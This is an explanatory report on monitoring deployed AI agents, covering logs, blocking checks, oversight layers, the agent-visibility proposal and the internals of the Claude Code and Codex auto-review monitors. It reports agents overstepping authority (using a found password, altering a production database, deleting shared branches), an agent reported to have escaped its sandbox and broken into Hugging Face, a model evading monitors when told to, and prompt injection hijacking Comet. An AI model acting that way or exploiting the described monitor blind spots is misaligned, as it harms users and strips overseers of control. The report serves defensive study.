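# Real-time monitoring of deployed AI agents under regulatory oversight

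## What it means to monitor an AI agent, and who can do it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that it uses to carry out a task over many steps, such as running code, editing files, searching a database or sending a payment. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does and checking the record for signs of trouble. Monitoring is real-time if the check happens soon enough for a person or a program to stop the agent before it does harm, or while the harm is still small. The monitor is usually software, often another AI model, because a busy agent produces far more activity than people could read.

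A chatbot's wrong answer usually harms someone only after a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts directly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warned that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession with no human in between. The share of "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. They think that regulators and AI companies now broadly agree on the need for real-time monitoring, but that mature infrastructure for it does not yet exist.

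*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly deployed. It divides this measurement into six categories: function, continuity of service, interaction with people, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Monitoring an agent as it acts covers parts of several categories, chiefly function, security and compliance, and must also be done within a time limit.

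### A bank's agent

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Suppose one of these agents can also create accounts in the bank's records. When a customer applies online, the agent reads the scanned passport, calls an identity-checking service, requests a file from a credit bureau, compares the results with the bank's rules and creates the account. Bank staff look at the application only if the agent or a monitor flags it.

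The developer is the company that trained the model inside this agent. The deployer is the company that runs the agent for its users or its own staff, which here is the bank. One company can be both, as when an AI company uses its own agents to work on its own code. The agent may also run on a platform, a shared system that hosts many agents. The bank might rent one from a cloud company and run its account-opening agent there, next to others that check for fraud or answer letters. Platform-level monitoring, which the platform's operator builds in, covers all of these agents at once, whereas a monitor that the account-opening team wrote for its own agent would cover only that one.

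The record of a single run, from application to finished account, is a trace. At its simplest it holds the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, asks for more as a minimum:

- identifiers for the run and the user session
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies in force
- a summary of the agent's plan
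- every tool call, with its permission checks, outputs and errors
- the results of safety checks
- every alert, approval and human takeover

A bank that changed its agent's prompt on Tuesday needs the version numbers to work out which prompt the agent was using when it opened accounts on Monday.

### Who holds which record

The most capable models usually run on their developers' servers. If the bank's agent calls one of these models, no single company has all the information needed to monitor the agent.

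| What someone can observe | In the bank's case | Who holds the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The bank's standing prompt and the customer's application | The bank, and the developer for whatever the bank sends to the model |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts) | The grounds for accepting an address that differs from the one on file | The developer, and the bank as far as the developer passes it on |
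| Tool calls and results | The request to the credit bureau, the file that came back, the write to the account records | The bank, and the developer for the calls the model writes and the results it receives |
| Network and login activity | Which servers the agent contacted, and with whose credentials | The bank and its platform provider |
| Effects on outsiders | Queries arriving at the credit bureau | The credit bureau |

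*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company hosting an AI model and outsiders affected by an agent can each see. In the paper's account, the host logs each call to the model: the input, output, time, session and customer account. It does not see the machine the agent runs on, the tools themselves, any processing the deployer does beforehand, or what the agent then does in the world. An outsider such as a credit bureau can see a flood of strange queries, but nothing in them identifies the model session they came from.

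A model's developer has only a partial view even of its own customers' agents. When the AI company Anthropic studied how other businesses' agents use its models, it analysed individual tool calls and did not try to infer how those customers had built their agents. A developer that sees a single call to create an account might be unable to tell whether a bank employee has to approve it before it goes through. If the bank downloads a model and runs it entirely on its own machines, the developer has no record of the run.

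Pooling the records is hard. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Legal duties to keep logs can also be divided between companies. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system each keep the logs under their own control, generally for at least six months. An investigator who wants a full record of one bad account's activity may therefore have to ask several companies for it.

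### Three kinds of abnormal behaviour

An agent can simply make a mistake, such as attaching the wrong credit file when two applicants share a name. Its reasoning may look normal, and the error shows up only when someone compares the result with the evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the checks on its coding agent, describes a similar mistake in software, where the agent treats a shared resource as a test copy.

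An attacker can also hijack an agent through the text it reads, which is known as prompt injection. A fraudster could upload a utility bill that tells the agent, in pale type, to skip the identity check. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a real case from 2025, in which hidden text on a webpage directed Perplexity's agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract the login details. The evidence of such an attack is in the agent's input, so a monitor that sees only the agent's actions has to recognise the attack by its effect.

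The remaining kind is an agent that exceeds its authority to finish its task. For example, when the credit bureau rejects the bank agent's login, the agent uses another team's password that it finds in a configuration file. Anthropic's engineers call such behaviour "overeager", and their incident log includes an attempt to alter a live production database. They find it tricky to catch because the reasoning contains nothing hostile and each step looks like sensible problem-solving that goes further than the user allowed. To spot it, a monitor needs information about what the bank authorised, which a log of tool calls may not contain.

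These categories overlap. Anthropic files the deletion of some code branches under overeagerness, although it began with a misread instruction and could as easily be classed as a mistake. Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. In 2026, however, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues place this among cases of systems whose effective objectives diverge from their assigned mission. The cause may not matter much for stopping a harmful action, since the same block works in every case. It matters a good deal for fixing the underlying problem, because a clearer prompt might prevent a mix-up over names but would do little about a stolen password.

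### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or passes the matter to a human. The strictest form is a blocking check, which an action must pass before the agent can carry it out. After-the-fact review examines the trace within minutes of the action or later.

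The choice between a blocking check and a later review depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI counts financial transfers, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends stronger controls where stakes are high or where the agent can choose its own tools. For the bank, this favors a blocking check on the step that opens the account or moves money, while a nightly review may be enough for the wording of a welcome letter. A later review still limits damage if it happens quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A review after ten minutes would have prevented most of that exposure.

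A monitor can err by flagging a harmless action (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss, or false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions not flagged, so the two percentages refer to very different totals. Suppose a bank's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The monitor would catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be for a harmful action.

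Anthropic's engineers note that tuning a given monitor to miss less generally makes it flag more. Each extra flag delays a customer if the check blocks the action, or takes up a reviewer's time if it does not. Human attention then becomes the weak point. Srikumar and Nguyen say that in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, people routinely miss critical signals among the false ones.

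A company can also lose a true alert after the monitor has raised it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of after-the-fact review, points out that later filters may discard a flagged transcript before any human reads it. If a first monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and the later filters pass on 80% of those, reviewers see 72% of harmful runs. The miss rate that matters is the 28% for the whole chain, which the first monitor's 10% understates.

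### Layers of detectors and layers of overseers

People who recommend "layered" monitoring can mean two quite different arrangements.

One company can run several detectors. Partnership on AI argues that no single control will catch every failure, so a company should place controls before actions, during execution and across steps. A bank whose agent processes applications could scan uploaded documents for planted instructions, run a blocking check on writes to the account records, and look for patterns over many applications. A fraudster's utility bill containing such instructions would have to get past the scan and then produce an action that passed the blocking check. Extra detectors add less protection if they fail for the same reasons, as two monitors built on the same model may well do.

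The other arrangement is a set of human overseers with different jobs and time horizons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation designates people to watch a system and intervene when they see a risk. It distinguishes at least three layers of oversight.

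- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient; at the bank it is the operator who freezes one suspicious account.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many runs and changes the system. A developer might notice that the agent has begun to accept expired passports and retrain the model or rewrite the prompt.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. The bank's compliance officer could insist on a change after a string of customer complaints.

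In their scheme, a wider layer of risk control that includes the law surrounds all three. A public regulator's work is much like the compliance officer's, but the regulator is further removed and usually has less information.

These people are connected by escalation, which means passing an alert to a person or body with the authority to stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which succeeds only if the right information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer reads it correctly. Intervention then needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible in the time left. An employee who sees the bad account but has no authority to freeze it has met the conditions for monitoring but cannot intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement can create an illusion of human control. They also accept that real-time human oversight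 may be infeasible where many agents interact. In those cases, software has to handle immediate stops, and people work mostly in the slower layers.

A company can be strong in one arrangement and weak in the other. The bank might run five good detectors but have nobody on duty at night with the authority to act on their alerts, or it might have three diligent overseers who all read the same incomplete log.

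### What a regulator could do

A regulator takes no part in the agent's run, so it has to start from information that someone else recorded. In principle it could receive reports of harm or near misses, demand traces and other records, or send inspectors to look at the systems and question staff. If it found a fault, it could suspend the agent's use, impose a fine, or order the bank or the developer to change the agent. The law determines which of these powers a given authority has, and over which companies.

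Almost all of this happens more slowly than an agent acts. By the time a report arrives, the account has been open for days. A regulator can therefore influence real-time monitoring mostly indirectly, by requiring that a monitor exist, testing whether it works, and penalising a company that ignored its own alerts. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures, and that question applies to each of these steps. A company's reports and records about itself will tend to be weakest where its monitor missed something, because the company may not know there was anything to report.

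### Confining the agent instead

Some people think companies should confine their agents instead of monitoring them, by running them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and giving each one only the few capabilities its task requires. An agent without permission to move money cannot move it, even if a hidden instruction tells it to, so no monitor has to catch the attempt in time. Srikumar and Nguyen, who report this objection, agree that such limits matter. But they reply that confinement only works against failures the designers can predict, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest.

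The reply seems right but incomplete. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The bank's agent has to reach the credit bureau and write to the account records to do its job, and those same permissions allow most of the harm it could do, such as opening an account for the wrong person.

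The argument that monitoring covers unforeseen failures is slightly overstated, because a monitor also depends on someone's idea of what trouble looks like and can miss a sufficiently novel failure. Access limits cap the damage even when every detector misses the failure. But they can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox, and a company that relied on the sandbox alone would have had no way to find out.

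## A proposal for visibility: agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs

When a bank monitors its own agents, its customers, the credit bureau and the regulator learn only what the bank tells them. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and eleven co-authors, addresses this problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they do so. OpenAI had already published a broader paper on preventing agents' failures, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, but Chan's paper appears to be the first to work out a full scheme for making deployed agents visible. The scheme combines identifiers on what an agent sends out, real-time monitoring, and logs of the agent's activity.

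The proposal focuses on agents already in use because testing before release cannot establish how an agent will behave. Users fine-tune models, connect tools and write their own prompts, so two agents that share a model may be able to do very different things. The proposal also covers agents that a company uses only internally, which the authors think may matter most at organisations such as banks and cloud providers. They offer a range of options without calling for immediate adoption, and want more research into the measures and their side effects.

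### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent produced an output, and may also show which agent. The deployer attaches it, with the developer's cooperation. An image could carry a watermark, and a request to another company's computers could carry an extra line in its header, the technical information sent with every web request. The deployer need not mark every output, and Chan and colleagues think identification matters most for significant ones, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold.

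Suppose the bank's agent asks the credit bureau for a file. With the least informative identifier, the bureau learns only that some AI agent sent the request, which is enough to count or limit such requests. A more specific identifier would single out this agent, so the bureau would know which bank to call about a fault. The specific identifier may need cryptographic proof of origin, since a fraudster could otherwise copy another agent's identifier.

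The identifier could also link to an "agent card", which might describe the underlying model (test results, past incidents), the agent itself (its goal, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent launched it) and the people and companies behind it. The proposal's example is a financial scam. Members of the public report suspicious transactions, and the regulator matches the identifier on them to a card, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

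Different parties could see different amounts of information. In a payment, the identifier might be visible to the bank, the other party, the company that runs the payment software, or any combination of them. Other agents might need to see it too. A card that names the user makes a scam much easier to trace, but it also ties every legitimate transaction to a person.

### Real-time monitoring

Under the second measure, the deployer or a tool provider (a company whose service the agent calls) monitors the agent in real time. Chan and colleagues stress that this does not require keeping records. A messaging service, for example, can delete an abusive message as soon as a filter catches it, without storing anyone's chats. Monitoring without records matters to business customers who want to protect trade secrets. When the paper appeared, some cloud companies already sold access to language models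 with abuse checks but no logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

A live monitor has to decide at once, so it can only find problems that are recognisable as they happen. The authors therefore think it is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a ban on leaking sensitive data. They also suggest flagging agents that gain unusual influence, for instance by moving more than a set sum of money or starting many sub-agents (agents that work for the first one). The deployer could pause such an agent until the user confirms the instruction, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. If the monitor stops an agent, its user could ask for a human to review the decision.

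The more intrusive versions combine information about many agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at once could overload a payment system, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. Correlated price changes by competing sellers' agents might indicate collusion, which nobody could detect by monitoring only one seller's agent. Catching either problem requires identifiers that show which agents dealt with each other, and probably data from competing companies. Outsiders would usually learn of a flag only if the deployer reported it.

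Kolt (2025), one of the co-authors, has since questioned how much monitoring can achieve. *Governing AI Agents* compares AI agents with human representatives, who generally know more about their work than the people they work for. The usual remedies for this gap are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these might fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. He still lists visibility among the principles that new technical and legal infrastructure should support. His objection seems strongest for monitors that combine many agents' data, because someone has to interpret patterns that no rule describes in advance.

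### Activity logs

An activity log stores some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later use. Both deployers and tool providers could keep one. The deployer's log could include tool calls, reasoning, the agent's self-criticism and changes to its memory. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to be better for understanding how a tool changes the agent's behaviour, and the provider's log for understanding the effects of the tool itself.

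Activity logs can vary in detail. A log may hold only short summaries or a sample of actions, or a regulator could require a deployer to record everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. More detail helps an investigation, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more about users.

How long logs are kept also matters. One example in the proposal is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the final choice and later assesses the people it hired. Any bias might become apparent only after a long time and across many companies, so the logs would have to outlast the agent. If the employer replaced it with another agent that inherited its memory, investigators might need to combine the two agents' logs.

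Access to the records can vary in detail and scope. An outsider might receive summary statistics, individual records without names, or records with names. Its access might cover all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specific ones for which it has given a compelling reason. A regulator could use totals to check whether account-opening agents reject more applicants from certain districts. It would need names to trace one fraudulent account, and under the proposal an independent adjudicator might have to approve that request.

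Of the three measures, logging has progressed furthest in official documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites logging provisions from the EU and China, and adds that an agent's log must allow someone to reconstruct an extended chain of decisions and actions, whereas reconstructing a single output used to be enough. The legal texts reviewed in *Agentic process evidence* call for logs but do not define a format for an agent's session, so two companies could comply and still hold records that an investigator would struggle to combine.

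### Agents that no large deployer runs

All three measures depend heavily on the deployer, which can already see an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues thought in 2024 that deployers probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. But a user can download a model and run it on rented or private hardware, or assemble an agent from several companies' services so that no single company sees much of it. Users who want to avoid detection have good reason to do either.

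Under the proposal, compute providers, which supply the hardware, could help with large deployments. These use a noticeable amount of computing power, which is usually cheaper to rent than to get by buying machines. If a provider found that a customer was running a vast number of agents, it could ask for proof that the customer had adopted certain visibility measures. This check would depend on the size of an operation rather than the harm it does, so it would miss a single agent that defrauds pensioners from a private computer.

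Tool providers can reach that agent because it still needs other companies' services. A bank could refuse payment requests from agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. The main weakness, as the authors acknowledge, is that an agent can avoid the API, the interface meant for software, and use the ordinary website as a person would. The bank could then test whether a user is a person, or demand proof of identity for risky actions, but agents might pass the tests or use forged documents. The authors hope that the convenience of APIs will keep most users on the official route.

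Some developers have since made their agents harder to identify. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found 6 that explicitly use browser labels resembling Chrome's and residential or local network addresses to make their traffic look human. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can browse "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

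A website that cannot recognise AI agents cannot set limits for them or trace a fault to its source. In a related dispute over websites' rules for automated visitors, Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. The comparison has some merit, since nobody expects a personal assistant to identify themselves before buying a train ticket. Incentives may be a bigger obstacle to identification than this objection, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. An honest developer therefore risks losing customers to a less honest one unless websites offer identified agents something in return.

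### Surveillance and concentrated power

Chan and colleagues devote much of the paper to the risks of their own proposal. If agents handle a person's shopping, letters and banking, a record of the agents' activity is close to a record of the person's life. It may also be easier to collect, because everything passes through the deployer, and either the deployer or a government could abuse it. Involving compute providers adds to these risks. A few providers dominate the market, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal the data from a provider with poor security.

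The authors offer several remedies for surveillance:

- collecting data in proportion to risk
- giving each outsider the least access that its task requires
- placing the data with a trust that decides on its use on behalf of the users
- publishing more about how companies collect data and what governments request

Restricted access looks like the most practical of these, since it limits the data to what a particular inquiry needs. However, it protects only against people who follow the rules, and a break-in or a change of government could expose everything the company has stored. Monitoring without logging gives better protection because it leaves no records to steal, but the bank would lack evidence if it later needed to find out why its agent accepted a forged passport.

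Collecting data in proportion to risk requires someone to judge the risk in advance, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent that can both book a restaurant and move someone's savings. A data trust could decide whether researchers may study old logs, but it could hardly review each decision a live monitor makes.

The worry about concentrated power comes mostly from the plan to use tool providers as enforcers. If useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, users will have to choose those deployers, even ones that log too much or do not support their language. Large deployers might also capture the regulators and shape the rules in their favour. The authors therefore favour exploring voluntary standards, with open-source software that lets people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. An independent body could certify the identifiers, and the authors mention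 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites.

Let's Encrypt shows that certification need not be controlled by a few big companies, but it certifies only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can check in seconds. An agent's permissions and safety record are much harder to verify. A free, automatic certificate could plausibly establish who is responsible for an agent, which would help trace faults, without establishing that the agent is safe.

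Another suggestion is for courts or regulators to consider compliance when deciding a user's liability for harm, instead of barring unidentified agents altogether. That should appeal to a bank with assets to lose, but it would not deter an anonymous fraudster. The authors accept that voluntary standards might give no visibility into malicious use. They also propose requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, and putting business uses before personal ones. This seems the best compromise of these proposals because it leaves most private activity alone, though it would miss harms that build up from many individually harmless actions.

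### How much monitoring an agent needs

Chan and his co-authors say that data collection should increase with risk but do not provide a scale. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, proposed one in its September 2025 report on real-time failure detection. The report's authors, who include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, rate an agent's stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone can correct it) and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do). The report focuses on more autonomous agents, in which a model's errors can compound over several steps. Its authors warn that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent.

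Applied to the bank's account-opening agent and to an agent that summarises meetings, the factors come out roughly as follows.

| Factor | What increases the need for monitoring | Account-opening agent | Meeting summariser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | Sensitive data, legal liability, regulated or health-related work | High: it handles identity and credit records in a regulated business | Usually low, but higher if the meeting concerns a patient or planned redundancies |
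| Reversibility | Payments, deleted data, sent messages | Mixed: the bank can close an account but may not recover money that has left it | Good while the summary is a draft, poor once the agent has emailed it |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory across sessions, extended planning | Modest if it follows fixed steps with set tools | Modest for one meeting, greater if it remembers earlier ones |

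The ratings support a blocking check on account creation, even though the bank agent's affordances are modest. For the summariser, an occasional review of samples is probably enough until someone allows it to email the summaries. A single mistaken address could then send confidential plans to a competitor, so the deployer would have to rate the agent again. Applying the factors to each permission makes more sense than applying them to the whole product.

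Partnership on AI's framework lists summarising content as a low-stakes activity, which is reasonable for most meetings. But it treats access to sensitive data as high-stakes, so a summariser can fall under both headings. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* makes a similar point about booking agents, where errors that look trivial, such as a wrong date, could damage a restaurant's profits or release personal information.

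### Linking the data that companies hold

The three factors describe one agent at a time, and some harms are visible only across a whole industry. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments collect data from companies about AI systems in use and link the different kinds together. They would then connect the results to specific remedies, such as a new safeguard. Their list of data that authorities could start requesting includes:

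- **from companies that host models:** the number of users, the volume of use by sector and region, and the minutes of downtime each month
- **from companies that build applications:** what people use them for, how far they rely on tools such as web browsing, and anonymised chat logs if users consent
- **on incidents and effects:** refused requests, closed accounts and reports of harm

Suppose one bank reports that its agent has been accepting forged passports. An authority that also had figures on model use by sector could estimate how many other banks rely on the same model and warn them. It could not tell from the bank's report alone how far the problem might extend.

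Stein and colleagues consider both voluntary and compulsory data collection. Voluntary requests are quick and flexible, but companies on good terms with the government may supply most of the data, which would bias it. Their example of compulsory collection is the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. The EU AI Act also includes some reporting duties. They also propose giving outside researchers funding and access to data that companies do not publish.

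Their evidence that this works comes from other industries and is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration links population-wide data on a drug's effects to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning or withdraw the product. Transport safety boards that investigate accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. The authors conclude that monitoring is more effective when an authority has a process for acting on the findings.

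They acknowledge that figures by sector or region could reveal market opportunities to competitors, and that sharing chat logs raises privacy concerns. The most awkward problem for monitoring is that a duty to report misuse may encourage companies to detect less of it. A bank with a good monitor would report more misuse than one with a bad monitor, and might look worse as a result. An authority would need independent evidence, such as customer complaints, to tell the two apart. Even so, the figures could help an authority decide which agents need live monitoring.

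### What agent products disclose

Surveys suggest that few companies have publicly adopted these measures, although the evidence is better for identifiers than for live monitoring. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first public database of deployed agents, and found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. The 2025 edition by Staufer and colleagues, the latest on the index's website, covers 30 prominent general-purpose products as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public sources.

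| What the public documentation showed | Products out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No default practice of disclosing to users or third parties that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable browser labels and network addresses that websites can use to verify the agent | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's web requests | 1 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
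| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes to confirm where a request came from. The signature is a working example of the identifier that Chan and his co-authors described, though it identifies the product that made the request and not the person using it.

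The figures on traces and usage cover what a user can see. Staufer and colleagues had no separate field for whether a developer runs a live monitor to detect harm, and a visible trace does not prove that the company keeps a log. They did not test the products, and "None found" in their data means that they found no public information, so actual practice may be better than the counts suggest. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 provided substantive comments.

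The sample also leaves out products for a single field and agents that companies use only internally, so an account-opening agent that a bank built for itself would not appear. The business platforms are the nearest equivalent, and for many of them the researchers could not determine whether individual runs are monitored at all.

Other evidence points to low uptake. Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the records businesses need for monitoring. In a Deloitte survey cited in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. The 21% is only a rough guide to uptake, because governance covers much more than monitoring and companies may overstate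 their maturity in such surveys.

Work on common standards for identifiers is at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) lists a government concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026.

In the meantime, the developers of a few models are in the best position to observe agents across many products. Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that this dependence creates possible single points of failure but also opportunities for monitoring. If a regulator relied on those developers, it would not have to approach every agent company separately, but this would concentrate power in the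 way Chan and his co-authors feared.

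## Layered checks in commercial agents: filters, reviewers and people

Few of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index disclose much about monitoring, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail how their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, are monitored. Both agents write software, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and both can stop and ask the programmer before each risky step. They now also offer a mode in which an AI model answers most of those requests, and both companies have published figures on how often that model is wrong.

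The checks run roughly in order, starting with those that use the fewest resources. Fixed permissions let plainly safe actions through. In Claude Code, a fast filter then checks everything else, a slower check examines whatever the filter flags, and a person steps in if the agent's actions are repeatedly refused. Codex has no fast filter and relies more on a sandbox to limit how many actions need review.

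### One command in Claude Code

In a case from the incident log that Anthropic describes, a programmer told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies may exist both on the programmer's machine and on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

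Claude Code applies fixed permissions first. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, without further checks. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review and undo those edits. A command to delete branches on a server fits neither rule, so it goes to a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block"). The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described.

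The classifier first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the command runs. Otherwise the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Anthropic's engineers say the classifier would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

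When Claude Code blocks an action, the session normally continues. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked the action and instructs it to find a safer path, so the agent might delete only the local branches. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the run.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. In the company's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without tool results, though,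 if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a database or made it up.

The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. To succeed, an attack has to get past this detector and also lead to a command the classifier accepts.

Agents that delegate work need extra checks. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent, but these look like a user's request to a classifier that monitors only the sub-agent, so every task seems authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the work, and can refuse the handover at that point. It runs the classifier again on the sub-agent's full history of actions before the results come back, but this check can only attach a warning.

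### A reviewer at the edge of Codex's sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, all without review. To contact a server or edit a file elsewhere, it has to request permission, and in auto-review mode the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

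The reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but text planted by an attacker can also reach it.

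| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions that skip the model's review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project folder, and narrow exceptions that the user sets | Anything the sandbox and its rules already allow |
| What the reviewing model reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and results, the request itself |
| Hidden chain of thought | Not included | Not included |
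| Number of stages | A quick yes-or-no check, then a reasoned one if flagged | One review by a reasoning model |
| Limit on repeated refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if company policy does not let users waive the rule behind the denial.

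Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

The fixed permissions limit what either reviewing model can catch. In both products, an agent can write harmful code within its own project folder without review, at least until it tries to run the code in a way that needs permission. Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review is not a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could stay inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent. They recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well.

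OpenAI has since added another monitor, for misalignment, at least on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the monitor checks all of the model's tool use for customers, in parallel with OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to, so checks on actions remain useful even where a company can read the model's reasoning.

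### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic tested its whole pipeline on three sets of actions. Trębacz and colleagues give approval rates for OpenAI's internal traffic and catch rates for synthetic tests, but no sample sizes. The table shows the catch rates as miss rates.

| Product | Test set | Sample size | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
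| Claude Code | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 0.9% denied, rightly or wrongly |
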